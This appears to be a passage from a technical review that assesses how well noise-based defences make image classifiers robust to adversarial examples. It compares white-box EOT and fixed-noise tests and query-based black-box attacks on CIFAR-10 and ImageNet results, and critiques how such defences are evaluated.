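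| CIFAR-10 network without noise | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, PGD adversarial training | – | 47.0% |
| Mean of the 98 RobustBench entries | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| Most robust of these entries, a WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ViT-B/2, a mid-sized vision transformer | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| ViT-L/2, a large vision transformer | 95.8% | 75.0% |

The two transformers come from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), by Wu, Song and colleagues. They used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises the network when an attack changes its output. A constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

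Raising $\beta$ should trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy, but Wu and colleagues found that it can lower both. For ViT-B/2, raising $\beta$ from 2 to 3 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 94.4% and raised robust accuracy by 0.1 points, to 71.3%. Raising it to 6 lowered clean accuracy to 93.1% and robust accuracy to 70.7%. If a noise defence beats the $\beta=6$ network on both measures, the reason might only be that $\beta$ was badly chosen.

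More training data helped far more than any choice of $\beta$. When Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 on the CIFAR-10 training set alone, it reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% under 40-step PGD. When an image-generating network supplied 90% of the training images, it reached 94.4% and 73.8%. Both figures rose by about 17 points, clearly beyond the earlier trade-off curve between clean and robust accuracy. The attacker had exact gradients throughout.

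Even so, Bunzel found that the RobustBench entries had clean accuracy 7.6 points lower on average than ordinary networks of the same or similar architecture. The difference was 7.9 points for entries with an exact match. The entry with the highest clean accuracy, about 95.2%, combines a robust network with an ordinary one, a more refined version of choosing between them with a weighted coin.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 may still have considerable room to improve. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which it grows with network and dataset size and levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fool people. The 90% figure is a projection, since no entry in Bunzel's list comes close to it.

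By this standard, PNI's 45.9% on ResNet-20 is respectable for a network with about one-fortieth as many parameters as ResNet-18, but it was measured with seven-step PGD. Even without noise, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored six points lower under AutoAttack than under seven-step PGD.

Learn2Perturb's 12-point gain on ResNet-18 depends heavily on its baseline, which scored lower under seven-step PGD than the PreActResNet-18 in the table did under AutoAttack. Learn2Perturb would lead by only about four points against the ResNet-18 baseline in the CTRW experiments, which reached 52.2% under 20-step PGD. Part of the difference between the baselines comes from the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, because the CTRW baseline had 81.8% clean accuracy and Learn2Perturb's had about 85%.

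The CTRW result is the hardest to believe. Its baseline of 47.7% under AutoAttack is credible, since the PreActResNet-18 scored 47.0%. With noise, the same small network reached 73.6%, within two points of the best RobustBench entry, although its clean accuracy was only 83.7%. Wu and colleagues needed a transformer nearly 30 times the size of ResNet-18, 10,000 passes through the training data and a large supply of generated images to reach 75.0%. It would be surprising if random factors at one layer improved robustness as much as all of that, and a badly aimed attack is a more likely explanation.

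SVHN has no comparable benchmark, because RobustBench covers only CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet in Bunzel's collection. Each SVHN result therefore depends on the baseline its authors trained and the attack they chose.

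## White-box tests that average over the noise or fix it

Designers of noise defences have mostly tested them with attacks that use one noise draw per gradient, or a single draw for the whole attack. A white-box attacker can strengthen the attack by averaging gradients over many draws. A tester can also fix the noise, so the attacker computes gradients on exactly the network that will classify the image. Under these tests, most noise defences lose much or all of their advantage over adversarial training.

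### Activation pruning and the five warning signs

In their own many-step test, Dhillon and colleagues found that activation pruning kept 76.7% accuracy at a budget of 4/255. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues reduced the defence's accuracy to 9% at almost the same budget, 0.015, and to 0% at 0.031. Both groups averaged ten gradients at each step, so averaging alone doesn't explain the difference. Athalye and colleagues also fixed a numerical fault in computing the pruned network's gradients, which exploded because the calculation divided by numbers very close to zero. Averaging can't correct this fault because it cancels only errors that vary randomly between draws.

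A randomized network sometimes misclassifies an image by chance, which makes an attack look stronger than it is. Athalye and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten trials. Accuracy was still below 10% at a perturbation size of 0.031.

Seven of the nine defences they studied relied on obfuscated gradients, and they listed five warning signs of the problem. Rakin and colleagues later argued that PNI shows none of the five.

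| Warning sign | Evidence about PNI on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack does more damage than a many-step attack | FGSM left 54.5% accuracy, PGD 45.9% |
| A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box attack | Attacks prepared on another network left about 75% |
| An attack with an unlimited budget sometimes fails | Accuracy fell to 0% |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | No sampling test |
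| A larger budget does not make the attack more successful | Accuracy fell as the budget grew |

Rakin and colleagues did not run the random-sampling test. They argued that it applies only when gradient attacks find no adversarial examples, and PGD had found some for PNI.

A defence can pass these checks even if its noise only weakens the attack. Suppose noise in the gradients makes PGD 30% less effective, so that at 8/255 it does about as much damage as it would at 5.6/255 without the noise. PGD still does more damage than FGSM, which suffers from the same noise, and more than an attack transferred from another network. Its success rate still grows with the budget and reaches 100% when the budget is unlimited. The defence therefore passes every check, yet its measured robust accuracy is too high. The checks are better at detecting attacks that fail outright, and Athalye and colleagues warned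 that they might not cover every case.

### PNI under averaged gradients

In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues attacked PNI with EOT. They trained ResNet-50 from scratch on 100 ImageNet classes and fine-tuned DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, on all 1,000 classes. The adversarial training and the attack used the same budget, either 2/255 or 4/255. PGD took ten steps from each of five random starting points. With EOT, it averaged 25 gradients per step for ResNet-50 and five for DeiT-S. The table shows some of the results at 4/255.

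| Network | Clean | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no noise | 78.1% | 50.9% | – |
| ResNet-50, PNI on weights, one coefficient per layer | 82.0% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| ResNet-50, PNI on weights, one coefficient per weight | 79.8% | 63.4% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-50, PNI on layer outputs, one coefficient per layer | 82.1% | 55.1% | 42.6% |
| DeiT-S, no noise | 65.0% | 27.2% | – |
| DeiT-S, PNI on some weights, one coefficient per layer | 68.8% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

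Popovic and colleagues tested 16 combinations of network, budget and noise. Each had higher robust accuracy than its noise-free baseline under plain PGD, and lower robust accuracy with EOT.

Applying PNI to the weights of ResNet-50, with one coefficient per layer, raised clean accuracy by 3.9 points and lowered robust accuracy under EOT by 6.4 points. One could expect a similar trade-off from milder adversarial training. All five kinds of noise tried on ResNet-50 at 4/255 lowered robust accuracy by about 1.7 to 2.1 points for each point of clean accuracy gained, as if they lay along a single trade-off curve.

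Noise may make adversarial training milder, because it disrupts the training attack just as it disrupts a test attack. Popovic and colleagues used a fast form of adversarial training that takes one large gradient step per image, so the training attack could not average out the noise over several steps. The network would then have trained on weaker attacks than the stated budget allows. The noisy network's clean accuracy of 82.0% fits this explanation, since it is close to the 82.9% of the noise-free network trained at 2/255. Attacking that noise-free network at 4/255 would be a good test. If it also kept about 44% accuracy, the noise would have had no benefit beyond that of a smaller training budget.

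The training loss might also explain the exchange. Rakin and colleagues gave clean images half the weight in the loss when they trained PNI, but Popovic and colleagues don't say whether they did the same or whether their baseline used the same loss.

The results for the other settings are mixed. At 2/255, PNI on the weights of ResNet-50 raised clean accuracy by only 0.3 points and lowered robust accuracy by 2.7, so the noise seems to have done more harm than good. The transformer in the table gained 3.7 points of clean accuracy and lost only 1.3 points under attack, which could be a real improvement in the trade-off. But the attacker averaged only five gradients per step, and averaging more might have lowered the transformer's robust accuracy further.

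The study does not strictly refute the checklist, because it does not show a single network passing the checks and then failing under EOT. Rakin and colleagues ran their checks on CIFAR-10, while Popovic and colleagues ran EOT on ImageNet and did not repeat most of the checks there. The conclusion is still probably right, because an attack that is only weakened should pass the checks on either dataset. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the checklist, but they accept that even this may miss some obfuscated gradients.

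### Adv-BNN and a better training attack

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, combined adversarial training with a Bayesian neural network. Two of them had also worked on RSE. In Adv-BNN, each weight has its own Gaussian distribution, with a learned mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the network draws new weights on every forward pass. Training minimises the loss on attacked images plus a penalty for departing from a fixed prior distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s_0$. For each weight, the penalty is a constant times

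$$\log\frac{s_0}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+\mu^2}{2s_0^2}-\frac12$$

The first term grows without limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero, so training can't easily remove the noise, though it does so in most layers under PNI. For a weight with mean zero, the expression is 0 when $\sigma = s_0$, 1.8 when $\sigma = s_0/10$, and 4.1 when $\sigma = s_0/100$.

In the 2018 tests, PGD drew new weights at every step. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.035, a VGG network had 45.4% robust accuracy with Adv-BNN and 31.1% with adversarial training alone. Clean accuracy was almost the same, at 79.7% and 80.3%. Without adversarial training, the Bayesian network was no more robust than an ordinary network.

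Liu and colleagues expected the noise in the gradients to cancel over many steps, and found that 1,000 steps did little more damage than 20. As with PNI, this plateau doesn't prove that the attack was well aimed, because the errors can't cancel much when the steps are large.

Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, instead averaged the gradient over several weight draws at each of the attack's 150 steps. Problems in the published code limited this test to STL-10, a dataset of 96×96-pixel photographs. Zimmermann also retuned ordinary adversarial training to get a stronger baseline. The table combines the two sets of results.

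| Network and attack on STL-10 | Clean | Budget 0.035 | Budget 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, original settings | 63.2% | 27.4% | 7.0% |
| Adversarial training, retuned | 53.9% | 30.6% | 10.8% |
| Adv-BNN, one draw per step | 59.9% | 37.6% | 21.1% |
| Adv-BNN, averaged gradients | 59.9% | 30.3% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN trained and tested with averaged gradients | 53.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

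Averaging the gradients lowered Adv-BNN's robust accuracy by 7.3 points at the smaller budget and 12.5 at the larger one. Zimmermann found no strong evidence that Adv-BNN was more robust than ordinary adversarial training.

Adv-BNN compares slightly better once clean accuracy is included. Retuning lowered the baseline's clean accuracy by 9.3 points, to six points below Adv-BNN's. Choosing at random between the two noise-free networks, with the odds set to match Adv-BNN's clean accuracy, would give a robust accuracy of at least 28.5% at the smaller budget and 8.3% at the larger one, compared with 30.3% and 8.6% for Adv-BNN. Adv-BNN may therefore keep a small advantage at the smaller budget. But the two baselines faced slightly different attacks, and a difference of under two points could easily come from the choice of training settings.

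The last row of the table supports the idea that noise weakens the training attack. When Zimmermann averaged gradients during training as well, clean accuracy fell by 6.7 points, while robust accuracy rose by 0.9 points at the smaller budget and 4.8 at the larger one. A stronger training attack would be expected to have these effects. This network was slightly more robust than the retuned baseline and had similar clean accuracy, though Zimmermann thought the choice of settings might explain the difference.

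### Why one comparison still found a gain

Averaging ten gradients per step reduced RSE's accuracy by only about 10%, and Dziedzic and Krishnan found diminishing returns from averaging more. They concluded that RSE's noise obfuscates the gradients and that EOT only partly overcomes the obfuscation.

The diminishing returns could mean that the attack was already using nearly the true mean gradient, in which case the remaining accuracy was real. But they could also appear long before that point. If one draw gives 32% of the full effect, for example, ten draws give 73% and 20 draws give 83%. The second ten draws add only 10 percentage points, but the attack is still too weak.

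Dziedzic and Krishnan found that adding activation noise of a fixed scale to adversarial training made the network more robust than adversarial training alone, even under PGD with EOT. Popovic and colleagues tested PNI, whose noise can shrink during training, whereas Dziedzic and Krishnan kept theirs at a hand-tuned scale. This difference may explain why the two results seem to contradict each other. The studies disagree less about PNI itself, because Dziedzic and Krishnan found it about as robust as adversarial training under C&W for most perturbation sizes.

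Noise in every layer at a fixed scale probably also makes the gradients more variable, so an attacker has to average more draws. Popovic and colleagues averaged 25 gradients for ResNet-50. Dziedzic and Krishnan don't say how many they averaged in their main comparison, though they reported the effect of averaging ten on RSE. They used up to 1,000 steps, but each step was 0.01 within a budget of 0.031, which is too large for the noise to average out much across steps.

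The datasets and baselines differ too. Dziedzic and Krishnan used small images, a budget of 8/255 and seven-step PGD for training. A seven-step attack averages out some of the noise, so noise should weaken it less than it weakens the one-step attack that Popovic and colleagues used. The network would then benefit more from adversarial training.

Restarts may have made PNI look less robust than it was. If a network classifies an attacked image correctly on 95% of noise draws, a tester who runs five restarts and counts any error as a failure will score the image as correct only 77% of the time. Popovic and colleagues don't explain how they chose the strongest of the five attempts, so chance errors may have lowered their scores for noisy networks. But this can't explain why EOT lowered accuracy so much more than plain PGD, since both attacks had five restarts.

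Both studies can therefore be right about the networks they tested. The gain Dziedzic and Krishnan found would be more convincing if they had shown that it stopped shrinking as the attacker used more noise draws.

### Random filters, redrawn and fixed

Dong and Xu, in *Adversarial Robustness via Random Projection Filters* (2023), used much stronger noise. In the first convolution of ResNet-18, they replaced three-quarters of the filters with random numbers that training never adjusts. Random projections roughly preserve the distances between data points, so the later layers can still tell images apart. The defender draws one set of filters while the attacker computes the perturbation, then draws a new set for the prediction.

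On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, adding random filters to adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 81.8% to 83.8%. Robust accuracy rose from 52.2% to 61.3% under 20-step PGD and from 47.7% to 64.4% under AutoAttack. As with CTRW, AutoAttack did less damage than PGD, which suggests that the attacks were badly aimed. Dong and Xu themselves explain the defence by the mismatch between the attacker's filters and the defender's. The gain nearly vanished when they moved the random filters deeper into the network, with accuracy under AutoAttack falling to 48.1% at the 14th layer.

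Fixing the filters would remove the mismatch, but it would also tell the attacker something that a real attacker doesn't know. Let $A_\omega(x')$ be 1 if the network with noise draw $\omega$ classifies the altered image $x'$ correctly, and 0 otherwise. For any image,

$$\mathbb{E}_\omega\Big[\min_{x'}A_\omega(x')\Big]\;\le\;\min_{x'}\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[A_\omega(x')\big]$$

On the left, the attacker sees the draw before choosing a perturbation, while on the right, the attacker has to choose one perturbation for all draws. Suppose there are ten equally likely draws, and each has its own perturbation that fools the network under that draw only. An attacker who sees the draw always succeeds, but one who doesn't see it succeeds only 10% of the time. In this example, uncertainty about the draw protects the network even against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

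The true robust accuracy of a random network is therefore at least as high as its true accuracy when the attacker knows the noise draw, and no higher than its accuracy under any EOT attack. Tests can only approximate this range, because an imperfect attack also overstates accuracy when the noise is fixed.

Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, proved that robustness of this kind doesn't need fresh noise. The defender draws $t$ sets of random numbers in advance, fixes them, and takes a majority vote over the resulting networks. In the ten-draw example, a vote over all ten networks is always right, because any perturbation fools at most one of them. In general, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the fixed draws, the vote's error under attack is at most $\delta$ plus the share of images for which some perturbation fools at least a fraction $\tfrac12-\eta$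 of all possible draws, provided that

$$t=\frac{100}{\eta^2}\log\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\delta}$$

Here $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of altered images the attacker can choose from. For each of them, the vote over $t$ networks is very likely to match the majority over all draws, and $t$ must be large enough for this to hold for every altered image at once. If a random network is robust by a clear margin on most images, a vote over enough fixed draws will be robust too, even when the attacker knows every draw.

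On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, each of an image's 3,072 values can take at most 17 levels, so $\log|\mathcal A|$ is about 8,700. With $\eta=0.1$, the theorem requires about 87 million networks.

Ahmadi and colleagues used 11 in their experiment. They also trained a separate network for each fixed set of filters, which the theorem doesn't cover. The table compares the vote over these networks with a vote over 30 fresh draws in Dong and Xu's method.

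| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 11 networks with fixed filters | 30 draws of fresh filters |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| FGSM | 66.0% | 64.5% |
| PGD | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| AutoAttack | 67.0% | 65.9% |

Without a properly aimed attack on all 11 networks together, the 67.0% is weak evidence that the fixed version is robust. If the figure is accurate, fresh randomness is unnecessary, and the robustness comes from training and voting. However, AutoAttack again did less damage than PGD. Lucky noise draws can't explain this for the fixed networks, because their vote always gives the same answer for the same image. The vote itself is a more likely reason. A vote count stays constant until one network changes its answer, so it has no useful gradient, and the attacker has to substitute something smoother, such as the sum of the networks' class probabilities. Ahmadi and colleagues don't mention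 such a substitute in their description of the attacks.

### The same test on diffusion-based purification

Purification defences such as DiffPure are a similar case. They add noise to an image, then remove it with an image-generating diffusion model. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) attacked such a defence under two conditions, one with random noise and one with the same noise in both the attack and the test.

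| Dataset and budget | Random noise, plain attack | Random noise, EOT | Fixed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

Yuezhang and Wei count the accuracy that remains with fixed noise as genuine robustness and attribute the rest to randomness making good attacks hard to find. By that division, randomness would account for about 48 of the 71.9 points of accuracy under plain PGD on CIFAR-10.

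They found a plausible source for the part that remains. With fixed noise, purification moved slightly different versions of an image closer together, reducing their typical distance from their centre from about 1.0 to 0.24, so an attacker's change has less effect on the classifier. With random noise, the distance grew to about 3.3.

Yuezhang and Wei also argue that EOT is a transfer attack, because it targets the average network while the defender uses a single draw of the noise. On CIFAR-10, the EOT perturbation had an average cosine similarity of 0.17 with the best perturbation they found for a fixed draw. Perturbations computed on two fixed draws had a cosine similarity of 0.08.

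If gradients vary a lot from draw to draw, even the exact mean gradient has a low cosine with the gradient of a single draw, so the low cosine doesn't prove that EOT failed to find the best available attack. Part of what Yuezhang and Wei call gradient masking could therefore be real protection against an attacker who can't know the draw. If the attacks were nearly perfect, the true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would lie between 23.7% and 59.3%. But Yuezhang and Wei cite stronger EOT attacks on DiffPure that left about 46%, and a separate fixed-noise test that left 16.8%, so both ends of the range are probably too high.

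Noise layers are likely to gain less from randomness than purification does. In the diffusion model, the random noise changed the output about 170 times as much as small changes to the image did, measured by variance. Learned noise in an adversarially trained network is usually much weaker. A tester could still run the same test on a PNI or RSE network by fixing one noise draw, attacking the network with that draw in place, and repeating this over many draws. Switching the noise off, as Rakin and colleagues did, is a different test, because it removes any disturbance that the network has learned to use.

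### Reporting robust accuracy for a random network

The version of AutoAttack for random defences is a common starting point. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) applied it to a network of coupled oscillators with random starting states. They pretrained the network to predict one altered view of an image from another, then trained it on clean images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with each gradient averaged over 20 draws, robust accuracy was 76.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points across independently trained networks.

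They strengthened their evaluation by adding Square Attack, attacks transferred from another network, and PGD with five restarts and 10 to 100 steps, averaging five gradients per step. They also rightly treated RobustBench scores for deterministic networks only as context, because those networks faced the standard version of AutoAttack.

A high score on AutoAttack's random version can still be misleading. Habibi and colleagues list DiffPure at 71.3% under the same procedure, about 25 points higher than under the stronger EOT attacks that Yuezhang and Wei cite. A score of 76.6% without any adversarial training would slightly exceed the best RobustBench result in Bunzel's collection, but it needs to be tested with equally strong attacks before anyone can rely on it.

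Testers should therefore vary the number of draws and report robust accuracy as that number grows. Athalye and colleagues argue that slowing attacks down does not make a defence more robust, so a limit of 10 or 20 draws makes sense only if further draws no longer strengthen the attack.

Athalye and colleagues also recommend running several attacks and keeping the most damaging one for each image. With a random network, the tester should choose that attack first and then measure accuracy on fresh noise draws, so that a single chance error doesn't count as a successful attack. The tester should also report whether the defender predicts from one noise draw or averages over several, and the attacker should target the same kind of prediction.

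Habibi and colleagues also built a version of their network with deterministic starting states, which makes the result easier to check. Every run of that version gives the same gradient, so averaging is unnecessary and high robust accuracy couldn't be due to too few noise draws.

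## Tests by attackers who see only the outputs

A company that offers an image classifier online can keep the network's weights secret. An outside attacker must then either prepare adversarial images on a substitute network or send many queries to the real one and learn from its outputs. Query attacks don't use the real network's gradients, but noise disturbs the outputs they rely on. They are therefore a weaker test of a noisy network than of a deterministic one.

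### Searching with noisy answers

Some services return a score for every class. The attacker can then estimate a gradient by comparing two nearby images. If $m$ is the margin by which the correct class leads, $u$ a random direction and $s$ the size of the step, the estimate is

$$g=\frac{m(x+su)-m(x)}{s}\,u$$

The NES attack (short for natural evolution strategies) estimates the gradient by measuring how the output changes when the image is shifted in many random directions, then averaging those directions weighted by the changes. It then continues much like PGD. Square Attack changes a random square of the image and keeps the change if the correct class's margin over the other classes falls, so it needs no gradient estimate.

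Other services return only the predicted class. A label-only attack starts from a heavily altered image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. The Boundary attack does this with a random walk along the decision boundary.

With a noise layer in the network, each answer contains a different random error. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) found that noise of scale 0.01 on CIFAR-10 images gave the loss a standard deviation of about 0.04. The difference between two noisy answers then has a standard deviation of $0.04\sqrt2\approx0.057$. If an attacker changes an image in a way that shifts the loss by 0.004, and queries the original and the changed image once each, they will get the direction of the shift right only 53% of the time. This rises to 84% with 200 queries per image and to 98% with 800 per image, or 1,600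 in total. If the change shifts the loss by 0.04, two queries per image are enough for 84%.

An attacker doesn't need to judge every change correctly, since many slightly favourable decisions add up. But the example shows why the size of the step matters. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, analysed how often noise makes the attacker keep a bad change or reject a good one. For small random steps, the probability works out as

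$$P=\frac1\pi\arctan\left(\frac{\sqrt2\,\sigma\,\|\nabla_h m\|}{s\,\|\nabla_x m\|}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise scale, and the two gradients are those of the margin with respect to the noised values and the pixels. For noise on the image the gradients are equal. The attacker then errs 30% of the time if the step is as large as the noise, 4% if it is ten times as large and 48% if it is a tenth as large.

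Attackers can therefore counter noise by taking larger steps, up to a point. Qin, Fan and colleagues found in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) that NES almost always succeeded on CIFAR-10 when its steps and the image noise both had a scale of 0.01. But large steps give a poor estimate of the local slope. On ImageNet, increasing the step size from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the failure rate of NES from 5% to 23%.

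### PNI under transferred images and ZOO

Rakin and colleagues tested transfer between two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one with plain adversarial training and one with PNI. The PNI network had 75.1% accuracy on PGD images prepared on the plain network when the noise was on the weights. The plain network had 75.2% accuracy on images prepared on the PNI network. The researchers inferred from the similar accuracies that PNI doesn't weaken the attack, since a weakened attack should transfer less well.

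The inference is doubtful. Noise may make a perturbation weaker but also less specific to one network, which would help it transfer, and the two effects could cancel. Transfer was also a mild test here, since it lowered accuracy by roughly ten percentage points from the about 85% that adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks reach on clean images.

PNI looks better against ZOO, which estimates the gradient from scores. On 200 test images, ZOO succeeded 57.7% of the time with weight noise, 69.6% with activation noise and 50.0% with both, compared with nearly 80% for adversarial training alone. With so few images, the difference between weight noise and the combination could be chance, but the drop from 80% is too large to be.

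Noise distorts an estimate most when it compares scores for nearly identical images, as ZOO does, and Rakin and colleagues don't mention repeating queries to average the noise out. ZOO also has no perturbation budget, like C&W, so a success rate of only 80% against adversarial training alone suggests that it often stopped too early. Its success rate against PNI was lower, as one would expect from noisier estimates whether or not the network is more robust.

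Qin and colleagues ran a broader comparison in 2021, testing seven query attacks on CIFAR-10. They allowed 10,000 queries per image and a budget of 0.05 for most attacks, tuned the step size, and let the attacker average up to ten answers. Square Attack failed on 61% of images with PNI, 50% with adversarial training alone and 24% with RSE. PNI also did better than adversarial training under four other attacks, but worse under NES (73% against 81%) and a close relative of NES. The adversarially trained network was an especially robust one published by another group, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise. RSE had the lowest clean accuracy of the three, at 84%, and did worst under six of the seven attacks.

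### Walking along a boundary that moves

In 2020, Dziedzic and Krishnan ran the Boundary attack for 25,000 steps against ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10. The attack first finds a random image that the network misclassifies, then moves from the original image towards it until the network makes its first error, and uses that point as its starting point. On the noisy networks, only about 20% of the starting points were still misclassified when the main part of the attack began.

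The low figure probably arises because the attack picks its starting point based on a lucky noise draw. Suppose the chance of an error rises by one percentage point with each step away from the original. The first error then comes after about 12 steps on average, where the network is wrong only about 12% of the time.

Dziedzic and Krishnan reran the initialisation until every image in the batch had a misclassified starting point, but the same problem returned at each step of the walk, and the attack failed against RSE. They noted that testing each direction several times would have helped but would have taken several times as many queries. PNI and the combination of fixed activation noise with adversarial training did about equally well.

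Label-only attacks are unusually easy to disturb with noise. *Closing the Gap* (2023) points out that they have to query images close to the decision boundary, where the network gives no class a probability above one half. Ordinary users mostly send images that the network classifies confidently, so noise can change many of the labels an attacker receives but few of the labels users receive. In the 2021 CIFAR-10 tests in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, image noise of scale 0.001 changed 22% of the labels during label-only attacks, and noise ten times as large changed 25%.

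But an attack can allow for wrong labels. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) builds on HopSkipJump, a label-only attack that finds the boundary by binary search. One wrong label can make the search permanently discard the half of the line that contains the boundary. On MNIST, replacing 5% of the returned labels with random wrong ones nearly quadrupled the median perturbation the attack needed, from 0.006 to 0.022. Taking a majority vote over three queries reduced it to 0.007.

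PopSkipJump estimates how noisy the answers are near the boundary and adjusts the number of queries to match. It kept the perturbation at 0.006 even with 10% wrong answers, and used less than half as many queries as the majority vote. It did as well against several published random defences as HopSkipJump did against the same networks without them. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues concluded that these defences add almost no robustness to label-only attacks. They didn't test PNI or RSE, whose training may have improved the weights, but their result means the Boundary attack's failure is only weak evidence that either defence works.

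### Noise in the hidden layers of a finished network

Nguyen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to hidden layers at test time, without retraining. To compare this fairly with adding noise to the image, they adjusted each noise scale until both methods reduced clean accuracy by about the same amount. The table gives their 2023 results on CIFAR-10 under Square Attack with 10,000 queries, where either kind of noise lowered clean accuracy by roughly two percentage points.

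| Network | No noise | Noise on the image | Noise in hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.1% | 27.1% | 58.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1% | 48.8% | 52.8% |
| DeiT (transformer) | 0.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| ViT (transformer) | 0.0% | 61.2% | 62.7% |

Hidden noise had a large advantage over image noise on VGG-19 and a small one elsewhere. But image noise did better against SignFlip, a label-only attack, with 86.0% accuracy on VGG-19 compared with 76.5% for hidden noise.

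Averaging removed much of the protection without extra queries. When Square Attack used its 10,000 queries to test 1,000 changes ten times each and averaged the outputs for each change, VGG-19's accuracy fell to 23.1% with noise in the hidden layers and 3.2% with noise added to the image.

Nguyen and colleagues' own analysis explains why. They assume the noise is small enough to leave the network's average output unchanged, and count an attack as successful if it changes the class with the highest average score. Under these conditions, every adversarial example for the original network is also one for the noisy network, so the noise only makes these examples harder to find.

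Adversarial training does remove some adversarial examples, and it worked well with hidden noise against an attacker who didn't average out the noise. On ResNet-20, with 1,000 queries, accuracy under Square Attack was 32.5% with adversarial training, 37.6% with hidden noise and 77.8% with both. One likely reason is that adversarial training makes the early layers less sensitive to the pixels. A trial change then moves the score less, so the same hidden noise masks that movement better. This effect would slow the attacker down far more than it would reduce the number of adversarial examples.

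### How far averaging gets the attacker

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, July 2026) compared several random defences on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. The table shows how often Square Attack succeeded within a budget of 0.05 when it averaged 1, 10 or 25 answers per trial change. The loss of accuracy is in percentage points.

| Noise | Accuracy cost | 1 answer | 10 answers | 25 answers |
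|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, scale 0.01 | 0.8 | 57% | 83% | 97% |
| Image, scale 0.02 | 3.4 | 57% | 74% | 95% |
| Hidden layer | 0.6 | 59% | 72% | 85% |
| Final scores | 0.4 | 57% | 70% | 87% |

When the attack used ten answers per trial change, it could make up to 1,000 changes, or 10,000 queries, per image. Without a defence, Square Attack succeeded on every image after an average of 115 queries. The attacker therefore needed many more queries against the noise, which in most cases lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

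Averaging doesn't always help the attacker if the number of queries is fixed, because it leaves fewer changes to try. With 100 answers averaged per change, the attack's success rate against image noise of 0.01 fell back to 84%. Qin and colleagues had found the same with NES on ImageNet, where averaging ten answers within a limit of 10,000 queries raised the attack's failure rate from 76% to 78%.

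Qin and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the attacker's error that stays above zero however many answers the attacker averages, and they concluded that averaging has limited value. But an upper bound on the error does not imply that the attack must fail. With unlimited averaging, the attacker sees the averaged network's exact scores, with no randomness left.

Later tests with more averaging support this objection. In a 2021 test, adding image noise of scale 0.05 to an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 raised the failure rate of Square Attack from 50% to 73%, while clean accuracy fell from 89.5% to 87.4%. *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2025) tested the same defence on a network of the same design, averaging 50 answers per change and allowing up to 500,000 queries. In this test, the noise raised robust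 accuracy from 48.3% to 58.6%, less than half the earlier gain.

On a ResNet-18, adversarial training alone gave 36.1% robust accuracy. Adding noise raised this to 46.1% when the defender averaged its predictions over 50 noise draws, but only to 37.4% when each prediction used a single draw. The ten-point gain may be real, because averaging turns the network into a different and possibly more robust classifier.

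Part of that loss comes from counting chance errors, because the attack checks for success after each of up to 10,000 trial changes. Ali and colleagues note that an image found this way often succeeds by chance and fails when tested again, although a persistent attacker may need only one error.

### A defence that cannot add robustness

A failed query attack is weak evidence that a model is robust, as Dashtbani and colleagues' own defence shows. The defence multiplies all the final scores by the same random positive number, drawn anew for each query. This doesn't change which class scores highest, so clean accuracy and the answer to any attacked image stay the same. Yet in their main test, Square Attack with 10,000 queries succeeded on only 43% of images when the factor ranged from 0.5 to 1,000, compared with 66% to 90% for the other kinds of noise.

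Square Attack's success rate against the defended network barely rises with more queries because the attack gets stuck. Dashtbani and colleagues suggest that the plateau reflects genuine robustness, but the defended network has exactly the same adversarial examples as the undefended one, on which the attack succeeded every time.

An attacker who knows the defence can cancel the random factor in a single query by dividing the gap between the first and second scores by the gap between the first and third, and so may not need to average. One of AutoAttack's two PGD attacks already uses a loss that removes the scale of the scores in this way. Dashtbani and colleagues tested averaging but describe no attack of this kind.

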